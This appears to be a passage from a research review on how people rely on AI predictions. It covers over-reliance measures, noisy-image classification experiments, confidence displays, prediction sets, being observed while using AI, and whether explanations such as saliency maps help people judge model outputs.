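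A person can beat the model by luck, so a small margin over it is weak evidence of good judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who blindly follows 7 of 10 predictions from a 70%-accurate model has an 18% chance of scoring above 70%. Someone who blindly follows 95 of 100 predictions from a 60%-accurate model has a 31% chance of beating it.

Conversely, people can rely on a model in the same way and still differ widely in accuracy. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 classes with a model that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let them tell exactly when it is right. Both follow every correct prediction and reject every wrong one. If one person is right 80% of the time without the model and the other 50%, they reach 82% and 55% with it.

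Schoeffer and colleagues' theory covers only tasks with two possible answers, where rejecting a wrong prediction automatically gives the right one. Their definition of over-reliance also works poorly for hard images. They say that people over-rely if, across a set of decisions, they follow the model more often than it is right. Matching those two rates is ideal for a person who can spot every mistake, but a person who can't read the images does best by following even a 30%-accurate model every time, which would still be over-reliance under this definition.

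In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) instead uses regret, the value a person loses by not taking the best action available given the true chances. Suppose an AI's answers are right 80% of the time, half right 10% and wrong 10%, and accepting them unchecked is the best option. If a half-right answer counts as half a mistake, someone who accepts every answer has an expected over-reliance of 0.15 (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 1) but zero regret.

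Biswas then ran a computer simulation, with no human participants, in which 400 artificial agents repeatedly solved a task alone, accepted an AI's answer or checked it at a cost. On hard tasks, the results were:

| AI quality | Over-reliance | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.119 | 0.441 |
| Low | 0.280 | 0.167 |

Over-reliance was worse with the poor AI, but regret was worse with the good one. Biswas says this is because agents with the good AI hardly ever used their own correct answers, while those with the poor AI had little to lose because they would have done badly alone. This explanation is incomplete, since the equations make an agent's unaided ability on a hard task the same whichever AI it has. The simulation is evidence that the two measures can rank situations differently, but it is weaker evidence that good AI systems cause more regret among real people.

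### When some mistakes cost more than others

The rule for following treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose a camera watches a campsite at night, and a ranger has to label a blurred shape. The model says "dog". Taking everything into account, the chances are 85% dog and 15% bear. Calling a bear a dog costs 20 units, and calling a dog a bear costs 1. The expected costs are

- answer "dog": 0.15 × 20 = 3.00
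- answer "bear": 0.85 × 1 = 0.85

The ranger should answer "bear", even though the model is probably right. "Bear" is the better answer whenever its probability is above 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%. A reliance study would record most of these decisions as under-reliance, for the same reason that it records sensibly copying the model's answer for an unreadable image as over-reliance.

Guo and colleagues' benchmarks can handle this, because their method accepts any table of costs and rewards in place of accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest a simpler adjustment, the F-score, which combines the share of followed predictions that were right with the share of right predictions that people followed. A version called F0.5 gives more weight to not following wrong predictions. In their example, hesitant and compliant people are equally accurate, but compliant people score higher on the ordinary F-score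 (0.75 to 0.60) and hesitant people score higher on F0.5 (0.79 to 0.70).

The choice of weights can determine which display scores best, so researchers should set the weights before they see the results. An F-score also doesn't account for which classes people confused. Following a wrong prediction of "dog" counts the same whether the animal was a cat or a bear.

### Declining to answer or asking for a better image

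Always following a 30%-accurate model is the best policy only because the participant has to answer. If they may abstain, and the best available answer has probability *p* of being right, they should abstain when

*p* < 1 − (cost of abstaining ÷ cost of a mistake)

With *p* at 30%, abstaining is better whenever it does less than 70% as much harm as a mistake. Passing the picture to a colleague may therefore be more sensible than either following the model or overriding it. Studies that allow abstaining should report the share of pictures people answered as well as their accuracy on those pictures, since people can raise their accuracy by skipping the hard ones.

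Asking for a better image is worthwhile when it would reduce the expected harm from mistakes by more than the burden of getting it. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right, and a second photograph would be as readable as the pictures with 95 degrees of phase noise, on which people are right about 86% of the time. Using the second photograph instead of following the model would reduce the chance of a mistake by about 56 percentage points, so it is worth up to 56% of the harm a mistake would do. If the camera is in the dark and a second photograph would be just as bad, it is worth nothing, so low confidence alone is not a good enough reason to ask for one.

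Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, work out the corresponding rule for a limited budget. Their method decides when to show a person extra information, such as a model's prediction. The best policy uses the budget on the cases where the information would reduce expected loss the most, and never shows it where it would do harm. Nobody can observe the same person deciding the same case both with and without the information, so they estimate the difference from separate people. In two user studies, their learned policy did as well as or better than letting people choose when to see the information. But people seemed less inclined to follow a prediction that appeared automatically than one they had asked for, so a policy that picks the right cases may still lose some of its benefit.

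An organisation can also decide which cases reach a person. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* found that the best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI. Once the cases were divided this way, showing people the prediction added almost no further benefit.

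## What people did as images became noisier

Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, ran the main experiments on how people follow a model as images become harder to read. In 2022, Tejeda Lemus and colleagues published a concurrent study of 132 people, 44 assigned to each of three classifiers. That year, Tejeda and colleagues also reported a concurrent experiment with 60 people and a sequential one with 75, with the participants in each divided equally among three classifiers.

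The experiments shared most of their design. To take part, Mechanical Turk workers had to name four out of five noisy pictures correctly in at most two attempts. They then classified photographs from a pool of 256, with 32 at each of eight levels of phase noise. The levels ran from no noise to 170 degrees, where the correlation between the original and distorted pixels is about 0.06. After every answer, the screen highlighted the correct class. Tejeda and colleagues told participants nothing about the classifier's accuracy, so participants could learn it only by watching how often its predictions were right.

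### Accuracy with three classifiers

The classifiers were copies of VGG-19 with different amounts of fine-tuning on noisy pictures. One was less accurate than the average person, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. Tejeda and colleagues report these results:

| Classifier compared with people | Assisted accuracy, concurrent | Assisted accuracy, sequential | Percentile of people's policy |
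|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 57% | 56% | 97th |
| Similar | 62% | 61% | 87th |
| Better | 68% | 65% | 92nd |

These averages cover all eight noise levels. People were nearly perfect on clear photographs and close to chance on the noisiest ones. Predictions helped most at the levels in between. On clear photographs, people made hardly any mistakes for a classifier to correct, and the noisiest ones contained very little information that the classifier could use either.

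People became more accurate with all three classifiers. With the worst one, the improvement is good evidence that people used judgement, because copying its predictions would have made them less accurate. With the other two, people were only about as accurate as the classifier alone, which they could have achieved by copying it. Tejeda and colleagues still call this complementarity, because they use the word whenever the person and the AI together do at least as well as either alone.

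Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also looked for automation bias in the study of 132 people. They reasoned that people with this bias would always choose the classifier's label and so match its accuracy exactly. People clearly outscored the worst classifier, and their accuracy differed slightly from that of the other two, so the researchers concluded that there was no automation bias. This test is lenient because someone who accepts nearly every wrong prediction but overrides a few will pass it. A stricter test would count how often people agreed with wrong predictions that they would have rejected on their own.

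The same study found that people's accuracy came close to the perfect-selection bound and, with the best classifier, was also close to the classifier's own accuracy. With that classifier, the bound therefore can't have been much higher than the accuracy people would have reached by copying every prediction, so good judgement could have added little.

The percentiles in the table compare people's policies with random ones. Most random policies are mediocre, so anyone who follows the model more when they are unsure and it is confident will rank high. Most individual participants ranked high, although a few had poor policies.

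People in both designs behaved in this sensible way, and they also switched more often when the classifier was more accurate. Tejeda and colleagues found no evidence that accuracy differed between the concurrent and sequential designs, but with only 20 to 25 people per group, they could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

### How a worse classifier still helped

A classifier can be worse than a person overall and still be better on the pictures that person finds hard. Suppose someone classifies 100 noisy pictures and would get 60 right alone, while the classifier gets 50 right. On 20 of the pictures, the person is unsure and the classifier is confident. The person would get 5 of those right and the classifier 13. By following the classifier only on those 20 pictures, the person gets

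60 − 5 + 13 = 68

right, 8 more than alone and 18 more than by copying every prediction. (The numbers are invented.)

This works only if the person and the classifier are unsure about different pictures. Tejeda and colleagues compared people's confidence with each classifier's using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both order the pictures identically by confidence and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was 0.28 for the worst classifier, 0.43 for the middle one and 0.47 for the best. When people had low confidence on pictures with up to 110 degrees of noise, the worst classifier had high confidence 31% of the time and the best 14%. Above 110 degrees, the figures were 42% and 36%.

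So the worst classifier made confident predictions more often when people needed them. Such predictions are useful only if they tend to be right, and confidence that has little to do with how hard the image is may be uninformative. But the gain in accuracy suggests that the worst classifier's confidence was informative enough to help.

People may also have benefited without following the classifier's top label. The display shaded all sixteen classes, so a participant who had narrowed a shape down to a bear or a dog could check which of the two was darker, even if the classifier's first choice was "chair". In Tejeda and colleagues' statistical model, people either keep their own answer or switch to the top label, so the model can't separate this kind of help from ordinary switching.

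### Showing how confident the model is

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' 2023 experiment on displayed confidence tested the effect of the shaded display. All 135 participants gave a first answer, then 66 saw the shaded display and 69 saw only the top label. The worst classifier in this experiment had not been trained on noisy pictures.

People changed their answers more often as the noise increased, and less often when they had been confident in their first answer. People and classifiers disagree more often about noisy pictures, and the researchers appear to have counted changes as a share of all pictures rather than of disagreements, so some of the increase with noise may only reflect more frequent disagreement. The increase therefore doesn't prove that people became more willing to defer to the classifier when they disagreed with it.

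The display of confidence had different effects with different classifiers:

| Classifier | Effect on the odds of a correct final answer | Effect on the odds of changing the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | −23% | +56% |
| Middle | No significant effect | +41% |
| Best | +14% | −30% |

If 60% of final answers would have been correct without the display, a 23% reduction in the odds lowers that to about 54%, and a 14% increase raises it to about 63%. People switched more and did worse with the worst classifier, but switched less and did slightly better with the best one, as would be expected if pale cells helped them avoid some of its mistakes.

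Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the worst classifier was poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence didn't match how often it was right. Suppose a classifier shows a dark green cell for 90% confidence but is right on only half of such pictures. Someone who trusts the colour will give up a first answer that had a 60% chance of being right.

But the worst-calibrated classifier was also the least accurate. An experimenter could separate calibration from accuracy by dividing every class score by the same number before applying softmax, which changes a classifier's confidence without changing its labels. In the earlier example of cat, dog and ship, halving the scores changes the probabilities from 67%, 24% and 9% to about 51%, 31% and 19%, and the label is still "cat". If calibration is the cause, people should do better with the version whose probabilities match its accuracy.

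The two displays also differed in more than confidence, because the shaded grid showed the classifier's second and third choices. These alternatives may have helped people when the classifier was good and distracted them when it was bad. Showing only the top label and its probability would have tested the effect of confidence alone.

The results may also be less precise than they appear, because the regression, as described, adjusts for noise but not for differences between participants. Each group had only about 20 to 24 people, who gave 192 answers each. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.02 (an invented figure), the margins of error should be about 2.2 times as wide, and both effects on accuracy would be compatible with no effect. This experiment is weak evidence that badly calibrated confidence misleads people, though the idea is plausible.

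### Replacing the label with a shortlist

A shortlist of classes, called a prediction set, can also show a model's uncertainty. De Toni and colleagues describe the usual method for making one, conformal prediction. The designer takes pictures with known labels and checks the probability the model gave each correct class. Suppose it gave the correct class at least 4% on 95% of those pictures. For a new picture, the system then lists every class given at least 4%. If the new pictures come from the same source as the old ones, the list will contain the correct class about 95% of the time.

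A clear picture usually gets a list of one or two classes, and a noisy picture gets a longer list. The lists include the correct class 95% of the time on average across all pictures, so lists for the noisiest pictures may omit it more than 5% of the time.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) tested such lists on people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. It used all 1,200 ImageNet-16H photographs at 110 degrees of noise, which people classified correctly 76% of the time without help. People had to pick a class from the list in the strict version of the test, but could pick any class in the lenient version.

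People did worse when they could also choose classes outside the list. De Toni and colleagues consistently found more cases in which the list contained the correct class and people still answered wrongly than cases in which the list omitted it and people found it anyway. This is evidence of under-reliance, on the same kind of pictures that produced encouraging results at Irvine. If a list contains the correct class 95% of the time, choosing outside it can help on at most 5 pictures in 100 and can hurt on the other 95, so people need very good reasons to do so.

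In the strict version, people cannot correct the list, so they are certain to be wrong when it omits the right class.

Much of the benefit of a list probably comes from its having fewer options. The perception model that explained the gain in the blurred-image survey gives a rough idea of how much. A viewer who is right 76% of the time with sixteen options would be right about 94% of the time with three, provided that the correct class is one of them. With a list that contains it 95% of the time, the viewer would score about 89%. (This assumes that every picture is equally hard and gets a list of three. In practice, the hardest pictures get the longest lists, so the gain would be smaller.)

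*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) compared two kinds of lists on three other tasks, one of which used ObjectNet's photographs of everyday objects. Some people saw lists whose length varied with the model's uncertainty, and others saw lists of a fixed length. Both kinds contained the right answer equally often, but people were more accurate with the variable-length lists, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. This could be because those lists were shorter on average or because their length showed how uncertain the model was.

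In two of the three tasks, people also answered fastest with the variable lists. In the third, which used the GoEmotions dataset, people without any list were fastest, probably because reading the options took more time than it saved.

The ImageNet-16H experiment recorded people's answers when the same picture came with lists of different lengths. Researchers can therefore use its data to estimate how accuracy would change with a stricter or looser list. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* reused the answers this way to study when a system should show people a list at all.

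### Following less when someone is watching

People may also reject a prediction because of how following it would look. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, tested this with 220 people on Prolific and pictures from the same noisy collection. Each person classified 50 pictures with 110 or 125 degrees of noise. After each answer, they saw VGG-19's label, and if it differed from theirs, they could keep their answer or switch. Almog told them that the model was right 85% of the time, which was true, and that it might miss some pictures that people find easy.

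All participants had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won a $5 bonus. Half of them also knew that a researcher would use the call to review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average. The bonus depended only on whether a participant's final answer to one randomly chosen picture was correct, so the review did not affect it.

When their first answer differed from the model's, people in the unobserved group switched 78.7% of the time, and the rate in the observed group was 6.9 percentage points lower. Over all 50 pictures, the difference was 4.5 points. Final accuracy was 80.9% in the unobserved group and 78.2% in the observed group.

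Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, then repeated the task with people who had more at stake. Almog hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online job marketplace, for $10 each, and analysed the results of 449. A human-resources specialist would score them, and a better score would improve their chances of a second job at double the pay. The specialist would see every worker's accuracy and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist was supposed to judge only how accurate they would be in another session with the same AI.

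Workers who could be seen using the AI switched their answers in 56% of disagreements with it, compared with 64% for workers who couldn't be seen, and their final accuracy was 76.4% rather than 79.1%. Knowing that the specialist had been assured of their good record on the platform made no difference. Workers who could be seen also spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were no more accurate.

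The workers had some reason to worry. Almog asked returning workers to score other people's results, and their own pay depended on picking accurate partners. They still subtracted slightly more for three extra switches to the AI than for one wrong answer. In another part of the study, workers chose which of their strengths a public review should emphasise. If the review might also reveal heavy AI use, 25.8% chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 11.9% otherwise.

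In the Prolific experiment, being observed seemed to affect mainly participants from ethnic minorities, but this difference did not appear in the larger Upwork experiment.

Almog's figures also make it possible to ask whether people switched on the right pictures. If people switch on a random share *s* of disagreements, their expected gain is

gain = *s* × (model's accuracy − unaided accuracy)

because the model's lead over the person equals the share of pictures where only the model is right, minus the share where only the person is right. The table compares this with the gain people actually achieved:

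| Group | Unaided accuracy | Switch rate | Gain from random switching | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, not observed | 46.8% | 78.7% | 30.1 points | 34.1 points |
| Prolific, observed | 47.3% | 71.8% | 27.1 points | 30.9 points |
| Upwork, AI use hidden | 55.3% | 64.0% | 19.0 points | 23.8 points |
| Upwork, AI use visible | 56.1% | 56.0% | 16.2 points | 20.3 points |

In every group, people gained about four or five points more than they would have by switching at random, so they had some ability to tell good predictions from bad ones. Being observed changed how often they followed the model but barely changed this ability. Almog reached a similar conclusion with a simulation. Randomly cancelling 14% of the unobserved freelancers' switches reduced their gain from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost exactly the gain of those whose AI use was visible.

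### Text questions with wrong suggestions

The strongest recent evidence that people struggle to tell right predictions from wrong ones comes from text-based questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled questions about facts, science, long stories, logic puzzles and whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. They then selected the questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, was least confident, since a person's help should be most useful there. Some people answered these questions unaided, while others first saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation.

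The main analysis covers 122 questions, which the researchers divided according to whether the model's own final answer was right:

| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, unaided | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Correct answers, with suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Answers that adopted a suggestion | 77.0% | 61.0% |

People adopted suggestions 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. This 16-point gap suggests that people had only a limited ability to tell good advice from bad. The suggestions clearly raised accuracy on the questions the model got right (by 17.4 points), but the 5.3-point rise on the other questions could easily have been due to chance.

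These percentages measure agreement rather than reliance, because people saw the suggestions before giving any answer, and some would have given the same wrong answer without them. The 61.0% also overstates how often people accepted a mistake. People who adopted a suggestion on these questions were right 22.0% of the time, apparently because the model's second suggestion was sometimes correct. Adopted wrong suggestions therefore made up only about 48% of the answers (0.61 × 0.78).

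Xu and colleagues interpret the pattern as over-reliance. But if the suggestions had often led people to abandon correct answers, accuracy on the questions the model got wrong should have fallen, and it did not. People who rejected the suggestions on those questions did only a little better, at 28.9%. It seems more likely that people had few correct answers to begin with and couldn't tell that the suggestions were also wrong.

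The effort needed to check a suggestion seems to have mattered. Xu and colleagues found that suggestions helped when they pointed to something easy to verify, such as a passage in a long story. Suggestions did harm on tedious problems that a careful person could solve alone, such as deeply nested true-or-false expressions, because people used them as a shortcut. People also tended to focus on the first suggestion and overlook the second, even when the second was right.

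### Why some people judged predictions better than others

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues give three reasons for their encouraging results: people are experts at recognising everyday objects, stating their confidence made them reflect, and feedback after every picture taught them what the classifier could do. Stating confidence can't be enough by itself, because Xu and colleagues also asked for it on every question. The other two reasons are harder to assess.

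The experiments did differ in feedback. The Irvine participants saw the correct class after each answer, whereas Almog's descriptions of the task mention no feedback on individual pictures. Such feedback could easily have helped Almog's participants. The published averages imply that when a person's first answer on Prolific differed from the model's, the model was right at least 73% of the time and the person at most 16% of the time. People who rejected the model's answer and then saw the correct class would have quickly learned that rejecting it was usually a mistake.

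Feedback is less useful for learning exactly when to follow a classifier. Over 192 predictions, a person can learn its overall accuracy to within about 7 percentage points. But dividing those predictions among twelve combinations of confidence leaves only 16 for each, and the margin of error grows to about 25 points. The Irvine participants probably learned from feedback whether they had a good classifier or a bad one. They may have already known to follow it when they were unsure and its confidence was high, since that is common sense. Comparing their early and late trials would show how much they learned, but Tejeda and colleagues did not model how policies changed over time.

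*Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence on learning. Students judged whether mammograms showed cancer, or which way a cloud of dots was moving, helped by an algorithm they knew was right 70% of the time. They could typically reach about 95% accuracy on the easier trials, better than the algorithm, but only about 52% on the harder ones, which is close to guessing. They ignored the algorithm on easy trials and relied on it on hard ones. Further chances to learn about the algorithm led them to use it more and to check its recommendations more.

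However, feedback doesn't always help. Liang and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which Arkes and colleagues gave people a simple rule for guessing which students had earned honours. The rule was right 70% of the time, and some participants were told that people who tried to beat it usually did much worse. Most tried anyway and scored lower than the rule would have. They departed from the rule more often when they got feedback, perhaps because seeing it fail encouraged them to look for something better. None of the noisy-image experiments compared people with and without feedback, so its effect there is unknown.

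Familiar objects can't explain the difference by themselves, because Almog used the same sixteen classes as the Irvine group and people still rejected too many predictions. People can also be selective without familiar objects, as Liang and colleagues' students were with moving dots. Familiarity may matter mostly because it makes checking quick. Someone who reads "bicycle" next to a noisy picture can look again for wheels in a second or two, whereas checking an answer about a long story may mean rereading it.

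Knowing the model's confidence in each prediction seems helpful but not essential. In the 2023 experiment, people who saw only the top label still improved with every classifier, including the worst. Almog's participants knew the model was right 85% of the time, but this figure was the same for every picture. A model that always reports 85% confidence and is right 85% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which predictions are wrong. To help people choose, the displayed confidence has to be higher on right predictions than on wrong ones. On the suspicious-behaviour questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence distinguished right predictions from wrong ones no better than chance, so showing it to people would not have helped.

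The last difference is how much a person's own judgement could add. In Almog's Prolific experiment, copying the model would have given 85% accuracy. Flawless choices between the two answers would have given somewhere between 87% and 94% (the perfect-selection bound), a gain of only two to nine points. Similarly, in Xu and colleagues' full set of questions, the model was wrong and the majority of people right on only 8.9%. With the worst Irvine classifier, people had much more to correct, and their judgement showed most clearly there.

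Experimenters can deliberately choose pictures on which people and a model have different strengths. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes an experiment with 180 people that did this using existing answers to ImageNet-16H. The experiment also tested a bonus that people could earn only when the model wasn't confident enough, which was meant to direct their effort to the pictures where it was most useful.

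Studies disagree partly because they compare people with different baselines. Almog's unobserved Prolific group scored about four points higher than if they had switched at random, and about four points lower than if they had copied the model. Almog also counts freelancers as successful collaborators if they beat the model's 85% accuracy. 24.7% did so when their AI use was hidden, and 18.5% when it was visible. But because each person saw only 50 pictures, about half of a group who copied every prediction would have beaten 85% by luck.

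## Whether explanations help people follow correct predictions

In the noisy-image experiments, people were somewhat selective about following predictions shown without an explanation. An explanation could improve this discrimination by giving people something to check, so that they follow more correct predictions and fewer wrong ones. It could also make all predictions more convincing, including the wrong ones.

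To tell these effects apart, a researcher needs the share of correct predictions that people follow and the share of wrong ones. Better discrimination widens the gap between the two shares. Persuasion raises both and leaves the gap about the same. In a yes-or-no task with a model that is right with probability *a*,

accuracy = *a* × (share of right predictions followed) + (1 − *a*) × (share of wrong predictions rejected)

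The table applies this to some invented figures:

| Display | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Accuracy if the model is right 75% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% | 65% | 60% |
| Explanation that improves discrimination | 80% | 40% | 75% | 70% |
| Explanation that only persuades | 80% | 60% | 70% | 60% |

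With a good model, persuasion raises accuracy too, so a gain in accuracy alone doesn't show that an explanation helped anyone judge the predictions.

### The apartment-price experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran the cleanest test of whether understanding a model changes how people use it. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, a formula that adds a fixed amount to the price for each unit of each feature. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either all eight or only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and people saw either its formula (the "clear" model) or only its output (the "black box"). With one exception, both models gave the same rounded price for every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

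The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who were given a model first practised on ten apartments. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People with the clear two-feature model were by far the best at guessing its predictions.

Understanding the clear model didn't lead people to follow it more. On the ten ordinary apartments, their estimates were not significantly closer to the model's predictions than those of people with the opaque eight-feature model. Following it more closely would have helped, since the model was more accurate than the people adjusting its predictions. The researchers had recruited enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so a large effect is unlikely. People reported slightly more confidence in the clear model's predictions,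 by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, even though they didn't follow them significantly more closely.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two surplus bathrooms alone added $700,000 to the price. People with a clear model had that figure on the screen and could have worked out what had gone wrong. Instead, they stayed closer to the inflated price than people with a black box did. (The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no true price, but people without any model valued it well below what the other groups did.)

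The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, in case New York prices had confused participants. The results were nearly the same. In both experiments, people with the clear eight-feature model, who had the most information, were the worst at guessing the model's output, strayed furthest from its predictions on ordinary apartments and made the largest errors.

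The third experiment, with 1,000 people, collected everyone's own prices first. The weight of advice didn't differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature model. Calling the opaque model a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why people with clear models corrected the inflated prices as well as everyone else this time. One was information overload, since a screen full of coefficients may distract people from an odd apartment unless they have already priced it themselves. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's output still on screen. People with a clear model could calculate its output, so they guessed high for the odd apartment. People with a black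 box guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step, which removed that anchor. Some participants saw a red message warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people with the clear model again stayed closer to the inflated prices, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. With the message, the difference between the clear and opaque models disappeared for the original unusual apartment. For a more extreme one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

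This fits information overload but doesn't prove it, because a message that points out the problem should help anyone who has missed it. People with the clear model may instead have read the coefficients and been impressed by them. Recording where people looked on the screen would help to decide between these explanations. Whatever the cause, a truthful and complete account of the model made people worse at correcting a large mistake in three of the four experiments, without making them follow the model more closely when it was right.

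### Saliency maps and similar examples on clear pictures

A linear formula is about the easiest model to explain. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that predicting its output takes only simple multiplication. Nobody can predict an image network's output this way. In the paper's experiment, 64 people studied example photographs and a network's results on them, then predicted whether it would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photograph. People who saw saliency maps on the examples were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't and about 50% for guessing. The maps helped a little, but people were still far from understanding the network.

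In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested whether the quality of a map matters when people make their own decisions. On Mechanical Turk, 1,058 people guessed the ages of people in photographs, which humans and networks both do fairly well but far from perfectly. Some participants saw no prediction, some saw only a network's prediction, and some saw the same prediction with one of three kinds of map. The "strong" map came from the network that made the prediction and mostly marked the eyes, lines on the face and the area around the mouth. The "spurious" map came from a different network, trained on photographs whose background brightness revealed the person's age, and it often marked the background. The "random" map showed blobs near the edge of the picture that were unrelated to any network.

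| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 10.0 |
| Prediction only | 8.4 |
| Prediction with strong map | 8.0 |
| Prediction with spurious map | 8.5 |
| Prediction with random map | 8.7 |
| Prediction from an AI named Pat | 8.0 |

The network alone had an average error of 8.5 years. People clearly did better when they saw its prediction, but none of the maps made a significant difference beyond that. Giving the model a name and a picture had as large an effect as the best map.

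Chu and colleagues also measured how far people's guesses were from the prediction. They call this trust, but it is a measure of agreement. Guesses weren't significantly further from the prediction even when people saw random maps, including when the prediction was poor. The study can't rule out a moderate effect, because random maps could have moved guesses away by as much as a year and a half within its margins of error. Still, people seem to have been remarkably tolerant of bad maps. They rated the strong maps 5.4 out of 7 for being easy to understand and reasonable, and the random ones 4.7. Some noticed that the map marked the wall but followed the prediction anyway because the age sounded right.

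These photographs were clear, so everyone could see what the maps marked, but people couldn't work out an age from it. Knowing that a network used the wrinkles around someone's eyes doesn't help much in deciding whether that person is 45 or 55.

Similar examples may be easier to use. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested them against maps with 320 lay people. Each person saw photographs with a network's label and confidence, and had to accept or reject each label. About half the participants judged photographs from ImageNet's thousand varied categories, and the rest judged breeds of dog. One group in each half got no explanation. Others got one of the following:

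- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that most supports the label
- a map of the most prominent object, from a detector that knew nothing about the network being explained
- the three training photographs of the predicted class that the network treated as most similar to the picture.

The researchers reported accuracy separately for right and wrong labels, so readers can check whether explanations helped people tell the two apart or made them more likely to accept any label. Half of the ordinary photographs had a correct label.

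| Explanation | Varied categories: right labels accepted | Varied categories: wrong labels accepted | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 39.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Prominent object | 83.8% | 39.6% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
| Similar examples | 89.3% | 36.7% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

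With the varied categories, people who saw similar examples accepted more right labels and fewer wrong ones, which suggests the examples helped them tell the two apart. With dogs, similar examples raised acceptance of wrong labels by about nine points and of right labels by only four or five, which suggests they persuaded people to accept labels in general, and did more harm than good. Grad-CAM had little effect beyond making people slightly more likely to accept any label, right or wrong.

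The differences are modest, and each group had only about 30 people. Once the researchers added images they had altered to fool the network, similar examples significantly outperformed Grad-CAM and the prominent-object map on the varied categories. However, the researchers report no significant advantage over showing no explanation. On dogs, similar examples and Extremal Perturbation were both significantly worse than no explanation.

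The reversal probably occurred because people could use the examples only when they knew what to look for. When the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", the similar photographs showed birds with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater clearly lacked. When it confused two breeds of dog, the similar photographs showed dogs that looked almost the same to non-experts. Ford and Keane's participants had the same problem with Kannada digits.

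Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do on the natural mix of photographs, in which far more labels are right. On dogs, the group with similar examples scored highest, at 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for an automatic rule that accepted any label above a set confidence. About 71% of the natural mix consists of dogs that the network labels correctly with high confidence. People with similar examples accepted 97.5% of those labels, against 86.7% for people without an explanation, which adds nearly 8 points to their overall score. The explanation that left people among the worst at catching mistakes therefore also gave them the best overall accuracy, and a company that tested it on everyday photographs would conclude that it worked.

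Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test on varied categories with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who used similar examples were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time. The groups were far too small for a firm conclusion, and all the researchers had an explanation, so the result can't show that either kind helped them.

### When people can't see what the map marks

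Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, studied maps for blurred photographs. They imagined a smart camera that blurs its images for privacy. Blur harms the network's maps as well as its labels, so a map for "fish" may mark the man holding the fish. They trained a network on blurred photographs with an added penalty that grows as its map for the blurred photograph differs from an ordinary network's map for the sharp original. After training, the network's maps for blurred photographs resemble those for the sharp originals.

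In the main user study, 155 people each judged seven pictures with no, weak or strong blur. Each picture came with a label and either the map from the sharp original, the repaired map or the distorted map. People spread their belief over ten possible classes, and the class they thought most likely counted as their answer.

On sharp pictures, 99% of answers were correct regardless of the type of map. With weak blur, people made mistakes on 18.2% of pictures with a distorted map and 9.5% with a repaired one. With strong blur, about 80% of answers were correct, and the type of map did not affect accuracy. Most of those correct answers probably came from the label on the screen. People still rated the repaired maps as more helpful than the distorted ones under strong blur.

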